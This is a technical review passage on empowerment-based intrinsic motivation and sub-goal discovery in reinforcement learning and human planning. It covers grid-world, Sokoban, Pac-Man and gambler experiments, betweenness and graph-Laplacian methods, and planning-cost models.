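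High goal revelation does not guarantee success either. Suppose a human has two goals and achieves the chosen one 90% of the time, which gives a goal revelation of 0.9 bits. If somebody swaps the controls so that pursuing either goal produces the other, an observer can infer the goal just as well, but the human never succeeds.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches, and nobody had swapped the controls. Even so, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in only 57.8% of them. Claude, a language model, carried out the derivations and wrote the code, although the researchers take responsibility for the results. The main proof relies on established inequalities, and the small examples are easy to check by hand. Together, they show that an agent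 preparing for goals needs some empowerment, but that maximising it can be poor preparation.

### When the task arrives

An agent that has kept its options open eventually has to give some of them up. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani measure how many it can keep by calculating empowerment as usual, but considering only action probabilities whose expected value for the task meets a chosen minimum.

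Suppose the agent is at S in the two rooms, has to reach G, and looks one step ahead. The trip takes six moves if it goes east first and eight if it starts with any other move. If the agent chooses all four moves equally often, the average trip is 7.5 moves and it has 2 bits of empowerment. If the average can be at most 7 moves, it must go east at least half the time, which leaves 1.79 bits. A limit of 6.5 moves leaves 1.21 bits, and a limit of six leaves zero.

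Their method for choosing actions uses a weight that sets how much the task matters relative to empowerment. In one grid world, the shortest route to the goal went through a narrow tunnel, where the agent had few options. With a weight of 0.03, the agent stopped at the tunnel entrance. At 0.04 it went one cell in, and at 0.17 it reached the goal. An agent that puts too much value on its options may never finish the task.

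Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest that keeping options open helps when goals change without warning. In 10,000 simulations, they moved the goal to a random place after five to eight steps. After the move, the agent that had taken a longer route with more options did no worse than the one that had taken the shortest route, and perhaps slightly better. This is weak support for their suggestion. The goal moved in every simulation, so the results leave out cases where it stayed put and the longer route would have been a mistake.

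### Where reasons for goals run out

Fitness and preparation both justify an agent's behaviour by its contribution to something else, and one can always ask why that other thing matters. In an appendix to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume describes a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. Unless reasons go on for ever or in a circle, they must end with something the agent wants for its own sake.

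A single permanent objective, as in the 2026 review of intrinsic motivation, gives "rational" a clear meaning, because a goal is justified if pursuing it serves the objective. It also settles conflicts between goals. Without one, an agent that values both empowerment and reaching G, but has no fixed rule for weighing one against the other, has no way to decide whether to enter the tunnel.

However, ending the regress does not determine where it should end. An agent whose objective is to visit as few cells as possible would be perfectly rational to push against the west wall for ever. This standard assesses how well an agent pursues its objective, not whether the objective is good. Evolution can explain why an animal has its objectives, but that explanation does not show that they are good.

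A limited agent may also do better with several objectives than with one, and it need not work out why each one is useful. Singh and colleagues cite Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent that understood the world perfectly would do best by caring only about its number of descendants. An agent without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate things such as food and sex. The bird in the corridors fits this view, since it ate far more when it valued variety as well as worms.

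### What the rules of a world already contain

Anthony and his co-authors argue that the rules of a game encode part of its task, which would let a player make sensible moves before learning how to win. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them. A box in a corner can never move again, so pushing one there is usually a mistake, wherever the marked squares are. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost has no options left. Someone who knew only which moves were possible could work out that both outcomes are usually worth avoiding.

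This could explain why empowerment sometimes leads an agent to the state a designer would have asked for, such as an upright pendulum. Catenacci Volpi and Polani say this happens in "unexpectedly many cases", though not in general. The rules narrow down which behaviour is likely to be useful but do not determine the task.

Games are also favourable examples because people design the rules and the aim together, and usually discard games in which having more options does not help. Nobody has designed a natural environment to fit an agent's goals, although evolution may have adapted an animal's goals to its environment. The argument is therefore more convincing as a reason to avoid dead ends, which would spoil many different tasks, than as a reason to choose a particular destination.

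### Is the choice of measure already a task?

A sceptic could say that the designer of an agent without an assigned task has still given it one indirectly. The designer chooses the sensors, actions, horizon and measure, which together determine what the agent will do. For example, a designer can get an agent to stay at the door either by rewarding it for being there or by giving it three-step empowerment.

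The designer's choices affect what an agent does when it has no assigned task. If its sensors register only a can, the agent tries to control the can, and if its state leaves out the pet, it loses its reason to open the fence. In the optimal reward problem, the designer searches for the internal reward that best serves a separate aim. Catenacci Volpi and Polani note that researchers have used the same definition of empowerment in very different settings, but they use horizons of two, three and four steps in different grid worlds, and weights from 0.03 to 128.

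One reply is that, by the objection's reasoning, every agent would have a task, and so would a falling stone, because any behaviour is optimal for some reward function, such as one that gives 1 for doing exactly what the agent does and 0 for anything else. Evolution also shaped the sensors, limbs and drives of animals, yet people do not usually conclude that an animal's goals belong to evolution. An agent can therefore have goals of its own even if outside influences shaped it, though this does not show that any particular agent has them.

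A better reply is based on how much the designer had to know about the result. To send an agent to a particular cell in the two rooms, a designer has to have a map and specify one of 19 cells, which takes 4.25 bits. Choosing a horizon gives the designer much less control. Changing the horizon can move the agent from the centre of a room to the door, but no horizon makes the agent prefer an outer corner to the door.

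It also matters when the designer makes these choices. If a designer tries different horizons until the agent goes to the door, the choice of horizon sets the task much as a written reward would. If the designer fixes the horizon, sensors and measure first and then puts the agent in a world the designer has never seen, those choices cannot refer to any particular place in it. They still favour some kinds of outcome, but the agent has to find out which places provide them.

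## Sub-goals from a limit on how many plans are kept

An agent that maximises empowerment can rank the places it might go, but the ranking gives it no intermediate stops. In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv found that something like intermediate stops can appear if the agent keeps only a few of the plans it considers, where a plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance.

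The limit also has a practical purpose, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Anthony and colleagues give the agent a working memory, where it examines every short plan, and a long-term memory, where it keeps a few of them. They state the size of the long-term memory as a bandwidth limit in bits, so 2 bits allow four plans and 4 bits allow 16.

### How the agent cuts its plans

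The method, impoverished empowerment, begins with an ordinary empowerment calculation over a few steps. This gives the capacity-achieving distribution, the plan probabilities that maximize mutual information. In the earlier two-step example on open ground, these probabilities range from 1/9 for a plan that goes in a straight line to 1/36 for one that returns to the start.

The agent then sorts its plans into groups using the information bottleneck, a method that compresses one variable while preserving its information about another. Here it compresses the plan A into a group G while preserving information about the end state S. It looks for the grouping that minimises

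L = I(G;A) − βI(G;S).

The first term measures how much detail about the plan the group retains, and the second measures how well the group predicts the outcome. The weight β sets how much prediction counts, and the designer fixes the number of groups.

The algorithm starts with a random grouping and improves it in rounds. In each round, it sets the probability that plan a belongs to group g in proportion to

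p(g) exp{−βD(p(s|a)‖p(s|g))},

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A plan therefore moves towards groups whose outcomes resemble its own. The algorithm then recalculates the size and typical outcomes of each group, and stops when a round changes almost nothing. Different random starts can produce different groupings, so in later work Anthony ran the algorithm 200 times in each instance and recommended keeping the best result.

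Finally, the agent keeps one plan from each group, choosing the one that contributes most to its empowerment. The contribution of plan a is

I(a;S) = p(a) Σ p(s|a) log₂[p(s|a)/p(s)].

In the two-step example, this is 0.35 bits for a plan that moves in a straight line, 0.18 for one that ends on a diagonal and 0.09 for one that returns to the start. With nine groups, the agent can keep one plan for each of the nine end cells, down from 16 plans in total, and still have all 3.17 bits of empowerment.

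A tighter limit forces the agent to give up some end cells. Anthony and colleagues show a case with 64 three-step plans and 16 end cells. With a limit of 4 bits, the agent kept one plan for each cell. With 3.58 bits, which allows 12 plans, it dropped the four cells where the most plans end. On open ground, these are the cells next to the start, and nine plans end in each.

The agent can then treat the end of each kept plan as a new starting point. Its next options depend only on where it is, so it needs to keep only one route to each place. For a 15-step search, Anthony and colleagues used three rounds of five steps and kept 16 plans after each round. The agent examines 4^5, or 1,024, plans in the first round. Each of the 16 kept plans has 1,024 extensions, so the agent examines 16,384 plans in each of the next two rounds. The total is 33,792, compared with about 1.07 billion for a full search.

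The 16 plans left at the end extended far to the north, south, east and west, and reached more than half of the eight outermost corner points. The drawback of this saving is that an agent that drops a plan after five steps never finds out what it could have done next.

### Why doorways survive the cut

In another test, Anthony and colleagues cut 4,096 six-step plans to four in a world with walls and doorways. The four very often included a plan that went through a doorway. The paper shows a few typical results but gives no count of how often this happened.

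The two rooms from earlier show why it happens. An agent at S, the centre of the left room, has 256 four-step plans, which lead to 14 different cells:

| Where the plan ends | Number of cells | Plans that end in each cell |
|---|---|---|
| Left room | 9 | 15 to 36 |
| Door | 1 | 14 |
| Right room, first cell past the door | 1 | 2 |
| Right room, next three cells | 3 | 1 |

Each end cell adds 0.27 bits to the agent's empowerment, divided equally among the plans that lead there. The plan that goes east three times and then north is the only one that reaches its end cell, so it gets the full 0.27 bits. Each of the 36 plans that return to S gets less than 0.01. If the agent keeps four plans, at least one must go through the door, because a plan that is the only one to reach its end cell gets more bits than any plan in its group that shares its end cell with other plans. All four may go through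 the door if the right-room cells fall into different groups.

Anthony writes that a concept of sub-goals "can be seen to emerge" here, because an agent that has to discard almost all its plans tends to keep those that lead through bottlenecks between regions. This is better evidence of sub-goals than agents happening to pass through the centre of an open grid. In an extended search, each round of planning starts where the kept plans from the last round ended, so those end points affect how the agent chooses.

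Depending on the length of its plans, the agent may stop at the door, stop beyond it or treat it like any other edge of the room. With four-step plans from S, the most distinctive end cells lie just beyond the door. With two-step plans, only one plan ends at the door, but the same is true of the middle cells along the other three walls, so the door does not stand out. Anthony and colleagues report that longer searches also dealt with doors and bridges, but they call those results initial and give no details.

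The kind of limit matters too. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) greatly reduces computation by sampling a small number of action sequences at random, but this favours places that are easy to reach. Only five of the 256 four-step plans from S end in the right room, so an agent that sampled 16 at random would miss that room about 73% of the time. Impoverished empowerment retains doorways because the agent examines every short plan before it discards any, so the method limits the agent's memory more than its computation.

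### Plans that crowd together

Anthony found that the preference for end cells that only one plan can reach also pulls the agent towards extremes and leaves out central places. Repeated extension partly corrects this, because some plans turn back towards the centre in later rounds.

The tendency towards extremes may be a general feature of maximising mutual information. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) represents each course of behaviour by how often it visits each state. The possible courses form a geometric shape, and the paper shows that a set of skills with the highest mutual information reaches the corners of that shape. These skills can react to events along the way, unlike Anthony's fixed plans, but the tendency is similar.

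When there are fewer groups than end cells, the grouping is arbitrary. If every outcome is certain, L depends only on how evenly the groups divide the end cells. In the two-step example on open ground, there are 1,260 equally good ways to divide nine cells into four groups. Most of them put together cells that have nothing in common, because the algorithm has no information about which cells are close.

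Several kept plans can therefore lead to almost the same place. In the two rooms, three plans from S are each the only way to reach their end cell, and all three end near the middle of the right room. From these end cells, taken together, 11 of the 19 cells can be reached within three more moves. If the agent kept only two plans, one ending at the centre of each room, all 19 could be reached within three more moves. Anthony calls this idea "collective empowerment" but does not define it formally.

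Extending the plans can make the crowding worse. Plans that start in different directions may later converge, so that several of the few plans the agent can keep are routes to the same destination. Anthony points out that alternative routes would be worth having if the agent could keep more plans.

### What a little noise does

Anthony and colleagues found that a small amount of noise improved an agent's plans. They placed the agent among four rooms and let it keep four plans of four steps each. Without noise, the plans did not divide neatly among the rooms, but when each action had a 5% chance of being random, the agent kept one plan for each room.

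Noise gives the agent information about distance, because an agent that drifts off course usually ends up near its intended destination, so the outcomes of neighbouring plans overlap. Salge and colleagues explain that this overlap favours plans with end points further apart. Anthony compares choosing such plans to choosing signals for a noisy telephone line, where similar signals are easy to confuse.

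The agent also found an unexpected way to reduce errors. Many of the noisy plans needed only three moves to reach their destination, and the agent used the spare move to push against the side of the doorway. An ordinary move goes wrong 3.75% of the time, because a quarter of the random replacements match the intended action. (Anthony gives 3.25%, which appears to be a slip.) A push against one side of a doorway goes wrong only 2.5% of the time, because a push against the other side has the same result.

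The evidence for the neat division is thin, since the researchers show only two runs with noise and two without. Anthony also describes one plan per room as a Schelling point, a solution that people would choose without discussing it, but he reports no test with people. He also did not want to rely on noise, because adding it to a predictable world reduces the agent's control and makes it use moves to avoid errors.

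### Looking beyond the end of a plan

In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv used a forecast instead of noise. In soft-horizon empowerment, the agent considers plans of n steps and what it could do in the m steps after each one, but it commits only to the first n steps.

To make the forecast, the agent averages over every possible continuation of a plan, giving each the same weight:

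p(s|plan) = average of p(s|plan, continuation) over all m-step continuations,

where s is the state after n + m steps. The overlap between two of these forecasts is the strategic affinity of the two plans, and the information bottleneck then groups plans with similar futures.

Suppose an agent on open ground compares two-step plans by forecasting where it could be one step later. After going north twice it has four possible next cells, as it does after going north then east. Two cells are in both sets, so the forecasts overlap by half. The forecasts for going north twice and going east twice do not overlap. Without the extra step, the three plans would only have three different end cells, and the agent would have no reason to consider any two plans more alike than any other two.

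From each group, the agent keeps the plan with the highest predicted empowerment. It first finds the capacity-achieving distribution for all the combined sequences of n + m steps. It then adds up the contributions of every sequence that begins with the plan:

score(plan) = Σ I(plan, continuation; S), over all m-step continuations.

In Anthony's four-room world, the agent then kept one plan in each direction, and all four ended away from the walls, where the agent had more room to move.

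This removes the most obvious form of the preference for end points that only one plan can reach, but plans that go far still score higher. Anthony and colleagues say that it removes the preference. In the example on open ground, if the agent first discards duplicate plans, as the full algorithm does, going north twice scores 0.56 bits, going north then east 0.38, and returning to the start 0.25. Yet each plan leaves the agent with four cells to choose from on its next move. Going north twice scores highest because no other plan puts the cells furthest north within reach of that move. The advantage of going far probably explains why, in another test, an agent that started on a wall between two rooms always moved two cells away from it, which Anthony calls an artefact of the forecast.

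The forecast also takes a lot of computation. The full algorithm builds its n-step plans one step at a time and keeps about one plan for each end state, so the work in this phase grows with the number of states. The m-step phase still tries every continuation, so its work grows exponentially with m.

### A box in the doorway

Anthony first tested the method on a simplified version of Sokoban in which a single box blocked the doorway between the agent's room and another. As in the original game, the agent could push the box but not pull it, but here the box had no target position. Anthony expected that most people would clear the doorway if told they had four moves before an unknown task began.

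With n = 4 and m = 3, the agent kept two of its 256 plans. In 95.3% of outcomes over 1,000 runs, it pushed the box either into the doorway or to one side of it. The remaining outcomes were almost the same, except that the agent finished one cell away from the box. The method grouped pushing the box left with pushing it right, as two ways to clear a path, and treated pushing it into the doorway as a separate strategy.

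Anthony then increased m to 5 and left n at 4. In 92.7% of the outcomes, the agent now stood just below the box without having moved it. From there it could reach 38 different states in the next five steps, which is 5.25 bits. If it had already pushed the box to either side to clear the door, it could have reached only 31, or 4.95 bits. The longer forecast gave it time to push the box either way later, so it did better by waiting.

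Both choices make sense, but they look like different goals. An observer would say that the first agent wanted to open the door and the second wanted to keep its options open. Only m changed between the two cases, while the world, the moves and the agent's measure stayed the same. The additional forecasting also took the agent away from the answer Anthony expected people to give.

The test ends after the first four moves, so it does not show whether the second agent would ever push the box. If the agent planned again from the same position with the same horizons, waiting might still look better. It could then put off opening the door indefinitely, much as an agent that prefers empowerment can stop at the entrance to a tunnel.

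### Three trapped boxes

A harder puzzle had three boxes, each in its own small room. The agent could push a box out towards the main room, but almost any wrong move would trap the box for good. The 268 million possible 14-step plans led to 229 different states. Only 13 plans fully recovered a box, six for each of the top two boxes and one for the bottom box. Full recovery means getting the box as far out as possible in 14 steps, which for the second box was not quite through the doorway.

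Anthony set m to 5 and let the agent keep four plans. Over 100 runs, the share in which at least one plan recovered each box was:

| | Box 1 (top left) | Box 2 (top right) | Box 3 (bottom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 81% | 43% | 69% |
| Full or partial recovery | 93% | 53% | 82% |

Together, the four plans recovered all three boxes in 35% of runs and at least two in 58%. Combined with the percentages for each box, this implies that they recovered at least one in every run.

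Anthony compares these results with the 268 million possible plans, which exaggerates how surprising they are. The algorithm keeps about one plan for each end state before choosing its final four, so a fairer comparison is with four states chosen at random from the 229. At most six plans recover either of the top boxes, so at most six states count as a recovery, and four random states would include one of them at most about 10% of the time. For the bottom box, the chance would be under 2%. The agent did far better than chance, so the forecast clearly helped it find valuable states.

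These recoveries are closer to sub-goals than the agent's behaviour in the first puzzle. The agent values a free box for what it can do with the box afterwards, and the grouping by strategic affinity usually keeps separate plans for different boxes. The agent recovered box 2 least often and could not get it through the doorway in 14 steps, which suggests how much the horizon matters.

However, Anthony designed the puzzle so that trapping a box would reduce the agent's control, and he let the agent keep one more plan than there were boxes. He does not report what happens with two plans or with ten. Also, a free box is useful only if later tasks involve boxes. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment helps an agent adapt to unknown rewards in a finite world if those rewards favour no particular direction, but that it can provide no help if they do.

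### Escaping from ghosts

In a game based on Pac-Man, three ghosts chased the agent through a maze. There were no pills or points, and the game ended when a ghost caught the agent. Nobody told the agent to survive, but a captured agent could no longer move, so it had no empowerment. Anthony tried every combination of n from 1 to 4 and m from 0 to 4, with 100 games from each of three starting positions.

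When m was 0, increasing n did not help the agent survive longer. Without a forecast, the agent has no reason to prefer being free to being trapped by a ghost, because each counts as a single reachable state. It survived longer with m = 1, and generally did better as m increased further. When m was above 0, increasing n usually helped too, though the gains levelled off. From one starting position, the agent needed a combined horizon of three or four steps to survive.

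The exception was n = 2, which did better than the general pattern. Anthony attributes this to the layout of the maze around one starting position. He also adjusted the game to bring out differences between settings, using three ghosts because four usually caught the agent too soon, and choosing how strongly the ghosts avoided each other's routes. The advantage of looking beyond the plan is convincing because it appeared for every value of n, but the exact scores depend on these choices.

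The agent also developed a habit that Anthony at first took for a bug. It would move back and forth between two cells until a ghost was right behind it, then lead the ghost around the maze, which players of other games call kiting. A ghost in the next cell is completely predictable, so keeping one there gives the agent more control over what happens next. It also lets the agent die whenever it chooses, and dying counts as one more possible outcome in the empowerment calculation.

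The agent kept only one plan at a time in this game, so grouping plans did not contribute to its success. The results support using a forecast, but they do not show that a limit on the number of plans produces sub-goals.

### A gambler with a place to go

The gambler's problem is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A gambler starts with some coins and tries to reach a target number before going broke. On each round, the gambler bets any number of those coins, winning that amount with probability 0.4 and losing it otherwise. Because each bet is more likely to lose than to win, the gambler does best by making few bets. With 8 coins and a target of 16, betting everything at once succeeds 40% of the time, while betting one coin at a time succeeds about 3.8% of the time.

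The best play also has natural sub-goals. A gambler with 4 coins should bet them all to reach 8, then bet all 8 to reach 16. A gambler with 12 should bet only 4, because a loss still leaves 8 for another attempt. That gives a 64% chance of success, compared with 40% for betting all 12.

Anthony gave the agent one bet to commit to and a forecast of either two or three further bets. It kept a single bet for each balance, and all 100 runs gave the same results:

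| Forecast | Typical behaviour | Balances with an optimal bet |
|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | Usually bets everything | 9 of 15 |
| m = 3 | Bets enough to reach the target, or everything if that is not enough | 15 of 15 |

The second policy is known as bold play, and mathematicians have proved it optimal. But Anthony set the target himself by adding a "paradise" state, which the agent entered once it reached the target and in which every later bet was certain to win. This gave the agent complete control over the outcome of each bet and more coins to choose bets with. He presents the added state as a way to give an empowerment-maximising agent an explicit goal, and reports no results without it.

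The sub-goal of reaching 8 coins is therefore a step towards a goal that the designer supplied, so the experiment is not an example of an agent without an assigned task. The agent still found a good route, which is an achievement for a method with no ordinary reward.

The target of 16 may also have made the problem easier. Bold play with that target never takes more than four bets, and an agent with n = 1 and m = 3 looks four bets ahead, so it could forecast every well-played game to its end. With a target of 100, a game of bold play can last much longer, and Anthony does not report whether the same horizon would still work.

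### What the designer has to set

The same method produced all these results, but Anthony and his co-authors chose its settings by hand for each experiment:

| Experiment | Steps in each plan (n) | Steps in the forecast (m) | Plans kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-step search | 6 | None | 4 |
| Noise among four rooms | 4 | None | 4 |
| 15-step search | 5, repeated three times | None | 16 |
| One box | 4 | 3 or 5 | 2 |
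| Three boxes | 14 | 5 | 4 |
| Ghosts | 1 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 1 |
| Gambler | 1 | 2 or 3 | 1 |

The published soft-horizon experiments always used β = 3. When every outcome is certain and there is no forecast, any β above 1 leads to the same groupings. The choice of β matters more when forecasts overlap. For example, the forecasts for going north twice and for going north then east overlap by half. Putting these two equally likely plans in separate groups adds 1 bit to the first term of L and 0.5 bits to the information about the outcome, so separating them is worthwhile only if β is above 2. At β = 3, the algorithm will usually separate such plans whenever it has a spare group, so the groupings depend mostly on the number of groups.

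Anthony and his co-authors say there is rarely a correct number of groups. They suggest that combining strategic affinity with a method such as k-means clustering might identify natural strategies without a fixed number. However, standard k-means also requires the designer to choose the number in advance.

The horizons have the clearest effect on what the agent tries to do. Changing m from 3 to 5 made it leave the box alone, and changing m from 2 to 3 corrected its bets at six of the 15 balances. In the two rooms, changing n can move its first stop from the door to a cell beyond it. Avoiding dead ends seems to depend less on the exact settings than choosing a particular destination does. The agent avoided the ghosts better with any forecast than with none, and the three-box puzzle had far more ways to trap a box than to free it.

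Anthony and colleagues postulate that some form of bounded rationality is necessary for structured behaviour. Their experiments do not establish this, because they did not test an otherwise identical agent without the limit. The limit on memory forces the agent to choose which plans to keep, and with walls and doors in the right places, it often chooses a way into the next room. But the limit alone also produced crowded and arbitrary plans. These improved when the agent did more computation to forecast its future, so the plans did not become sensible because the agent computed less.

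Impoverished empowerment builds long plans out of intermediate stops but chooses the stops poorly. Soft-horizon empowerment chooses better stops, but Anthony and his co-authors had not yet applied the repeated cutting and extending to it, so their experiments don't show whether its stops would form a useful longer plan.

Anthony would prefer agents to set their own horizons. For example, an agent that notices a box eight steps away would plan eight steps ahead and consider what else it could do in that time before setting off. The designer would no longer have to choose the horizon, but the agent would already have to recognise that the box was worth walking to, and planning over the horizon was supposed to help it find that out.

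## Sub-goals from the layout of the environment and the cost of planning

Under a bandwidth limit, an agent tended to keep plans that led through doorways because few other plans reached the same places. Doorways are also useful simply because many different trips go through them. Several accounts of sub-goals build on this idea. Each starts from a set of tasks the agent might have to carry out, and the sub-goals it identifies depend on which tasks are in that set.

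### Counting the routes through a place

Şimşek and Barto look for sub-goals using betweenness, a measure from network analysis. A state's betweenness is the share of shortest routes between other states that pass through it. If several shortest routes tie, each counts as a fraction. As Solway, Diuk and colleagues explain in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (2014), the method weights routes by their cost and picks as sub-goals the states that score higher than those around them.

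The 18 cells in the two rooms, not counting the door, form 153 pairs. The cells are in different rooms in 81 of these pairs, so 53% of routes must use the door. The centre of a room has a betweenness of 29%, and an outer corner has less than 1%.

The two cells beside the door score highest, however, at 56% each. Each is on almost all the routes between the rooms, and also on the routes between the door and the rest of its own room. A method that picks local peaks would therefore choose these two cells and skip the door. This makes little difference to an agent walking through, but it shows that a bottleneck does not always have the highest betweenness.

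The calculation treats every pair of cells as equally likely to be the start and end of a trip. It also requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs, which is more work than planning any single trip.

### Sub-goals from the graph Laplacian

Another family of methods uses only the connections between states. The graph Laplacian is the matrix L = D − A, where A has a 1 for each pair of neighbouring cells and D has each cell's number of neighbours on its diagonal. An eigenvector of L assigns a number to every cell so that applying L multiplies all the numbers by the same factor. The smallest factor is zero, and its eigenvector gives every cell the same number. The next eigenvector's values change as gradually as possible between neighbours while averaging zero.

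In the two rooms, that second factor is about 0.08. If the outer corners of the left room have the value 1, the cells along the middle row, from west to east, are 0.99, 0.89, 0.65, 0, −0.65, −0.89 and −0.99. The values change slowly inside each room and quickly at the door, so splitting the cells by sign separates the rooms. QCut, which splits a graph in this general way, takes sub-goals from the boundary.

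Eigenoptions are skills built from the same numbers. The agent receives an internal reward when it moves to a cell with a higher number, and the skill ends when no neighbouring cell has a higher one. In the two rooms, this skill takes the agent to an outer corner on the left, and reversing the signs of the numbers takes it to one on the right. An agent that starts in the other room passes through the door on the way but does not stop there. A designer can therefore use the same eigenvector to mark the door as a boundary or the corners as destinations.

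### The hierarchy that makes solutions easiest to find

Solway and colleagues wanted a standard for judging which sub-goals are best. They simulated a learner that had to find its way through a set of rooms. Ready-made skills for reaching the doorways helped it find the shortest route much faster than a learner with no skills, but skills for reaching corners made it learn more slowly than the learner with none.

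Their standard comes from Bayesian model selection, which scores a model by how probable it makes the data. Here the model is a hierarchy H, meaning a set of skills, and the data are the best solutions to all the tasks the agent may face:

P(solutions | H) = Σ P(solutions | π, H) P(π | H), summed over all policies π that H allows.

If the agent begins with no preference among policies, each decision in a solution reduces the probability of choosing that solution, according to the number of choices available. A skill helps by replacing several decisions with one, and the agent can reuse it across tasks, but it also adds a choice in every cell where the agent could start it.

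Suppose the agent in the two rooms chooses among neighbouring cells, and each room has one skill that leads to the door. One shortest route from S to G takes 10.6 bits to specify without the skills and 10.0 bits with them. But a trip from S to an outer corner of the same room takes 3.6 bits without the skills and 4.3 bits with them. The skills therefore reduce the average number of bits only if enough trips cross between rooms.

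Solway and colleagues prove that the hierarchy with the highest score also gives the shortest description of the solutions and minimises the average number (a geometric mean) of random attempts needed to find one. Across the four hierarchies they compared in their rooms, this average ranged from 685 for the doorway hierarchy to 65,947 for the worst. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, the best hierarchy has three regions, one for each position of the largest disk.

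Their tasks are all the shortest-path problems in the graph, although the proof holds for any set of tasks. In four experiments with undergraduates, including one in which forty people prepared to make deliveries around a map, they found signs that people discover the best hierarchy without being told it. But the maps had obvious bottlenecks, and most theories predict the same sub-goals on such maps. The results are therefore stronger evidence that people use bottlenecks as sub-goals than that this explanation of why they do so is correct.

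### Trading the quality of a route against the cost of planning it

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, put the planner's running time directly into the objective. For a planning algorithm that finds a plan π in time t, the value of heading from state s to sub-goal z is

R(s,z) = E[−|π| − t],

where |π| is the length of the plan. With a set of sub-goals Z, the agent on its way to goal g chooses whichever next stop gives the highest total:

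V(s) = max [R(s,z) + V(z)], over every z in Z and g itself, with V(g) = 0.

The value of a set of sub-goals Z is the average of V over all the starting points and goals the agent might face. The best set has the highest average.

For example, suppose a planner in the two rooms tries every one-move sequence, then every two-move sequence, and so on, until it has finished the length that reaches its target. A trip from S to G takes 5,460 sequences. If the agent first plans two moves to the door and then four moves to G, the total is only 360. Averaged over all 171 pairs of cells, the results for a single sub-goal are:

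| Sub-goal available | Sequences tried per trip | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,487 | |
| Centre of one room | 800 | 29% |
| Cell beside the door | 247 | 56% |
| Door | 136 | 53% |

The agent uses the sub-goal only when it helps, and its routes don't get longer, so all of the improvement comes from less work in planning. The door is now a better sub-goal than the cells beside it because it divides trips between the rooms more evenly, and two medium-length searches take far less work than a short one and a long one.

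Whether a sub-goal helps depends on the planning method as well as the layout. A planner that searches at random until it reaches its target gains nothing from using the door as a sub-goal on trips between rooms, because it has to pass through the door anyway. Correa and colleagues found that a sub-goal halfway across an open grid made random search less efficient, since the search could otherwise have reached the goal without passing through that point.

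Correa and colleagues compared these predictions on all 11,117 connected graphs with eight states, with every pair of start and goal equally likely. With iterative deepening, a method much like the planner above, the best sub-goals closely matched the states with high betweenness. With random search, they matched the states with the most neighbours. That rule would rank the door last, tied with the corners, because it has only two neighbours. They also proved a link between random search and QCut, so a method that seems to use only a graph's connections can correspond to a particular set of tasks and a rather poor planner.

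### Which sub-goals people choose

Correa and colleagues then ran an experiment on 30 of these graphs, with a different group of people for each graph. They arranged the states at random around a circle, so that distance on the screen did not indicate distance in the graph, and showed only the links from the current state during a trip. Each participant made 30 longer trips, mixed with short ones that evened out how often they visited each state. For each of ten trips, the researchers then asked participants to name a place they would visit on the way and, in a separate question, to name a sub-goal. Finally, they asked which place participants would choose for instant teleportation.

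Of the 952 people who finished, 806 navigated efficiently enough for the analysis. The table shows how much each theory improved on the assumption that people choose at random, using a likelihood-ratio statistic in which higher is better:

| Theory | Direct question | Place on the way | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
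| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Hierarchy of Solway and colleagues | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| States visited most often | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
| Number of neighbours | 2,534 | 1,923 | 116 |
| QCut | 1,504 | 1,236 | 1 |
| Planning cost, random search | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Breadth-first search examines states in order of distance and never returns to one it has already checked. Among the theories that explain the purpose of sub-goals, the planning-cost account with iterative deepening did best, but plain betweenness did better than all of them. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like betweenness as a heuristic to keep planning costs low. That is possible, but calculating betweenness exactly would require finding every shortest route, which participants probably did not do.

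The comparison is a little unfair to Solway and colleagues because their theory divides a graph into regions, which Correa and colleagues had to turn into sub-goals. They did this by giving equal weight to every state on a boundary.

The link between stated sub-goals and behaviour is also fairly weak. On matched trips with several shortest routes, people had taken a route through their stated sub-goal 75.4% of the time, compared with the 70.5% expected if they had picked among those routes at random. The instructions had also told them that setting sub-goals might help. The study is therefore good evidence about which places people name as sub-goals, but weaker evidence about how they plan.

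People may not need an explicit calculation to choose sub-goals. *Learning to Decompose* (2025) reports that neural networks develop human-like preferences for sub-goals when they learn to navigate graphs.

### How much an agent has to know about its goal

Planning is not the only thing that takes effort during a trip. The agent also has to keep its goal in mind. In *What do You Want to do Today?*, van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010) define relevant goal information as the least information about the goal that the agent must consult at each step to reach a given level of performance. They find it by minimising

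I(G;A|S) − βE[U],

where G is the goal, A the action, S the state and U the expected reward. This is the same kind of trade-off as in earlier rules with an information cost, except that the cost now applies to using the goal.

In the two rooms, picking one goal out of 18 takes 4.17 bits. An agent that always follows a shortest route needs much less than that at any one step:

| Position | Goal information needed |
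|---|---|
| Outer corner | 0.22 bits |
| Door | 1.00 bit |
| Centre of a room | 1.16 bits |
| Cell beside the door | 1.40 bits |

At the door, the agent only needs to know which room the goal is in. In an outer corner, either of the two available moves starts a shortest route to 14 of the 18 goals, so the agent can usually choose a move without knowing the goal.

Van Dijk (2013), in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, calculated this quantity for a larger world of several rooms. Naming the goal took 9.4 bits, but the agent needed an average of only 1.06 bits per step to act optimally. It could never need more than 2 bits at any step, since it had only four moves.

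Even when the average amount stays small, its content changes. Someone walking to an office in another building first needs to know which building, and only later which floor. Van Dijk measures the change with two quantities:

new information = I(G;Aₜ | past, sₜ)

old information = I(G;past | Aₜ, sₜ),

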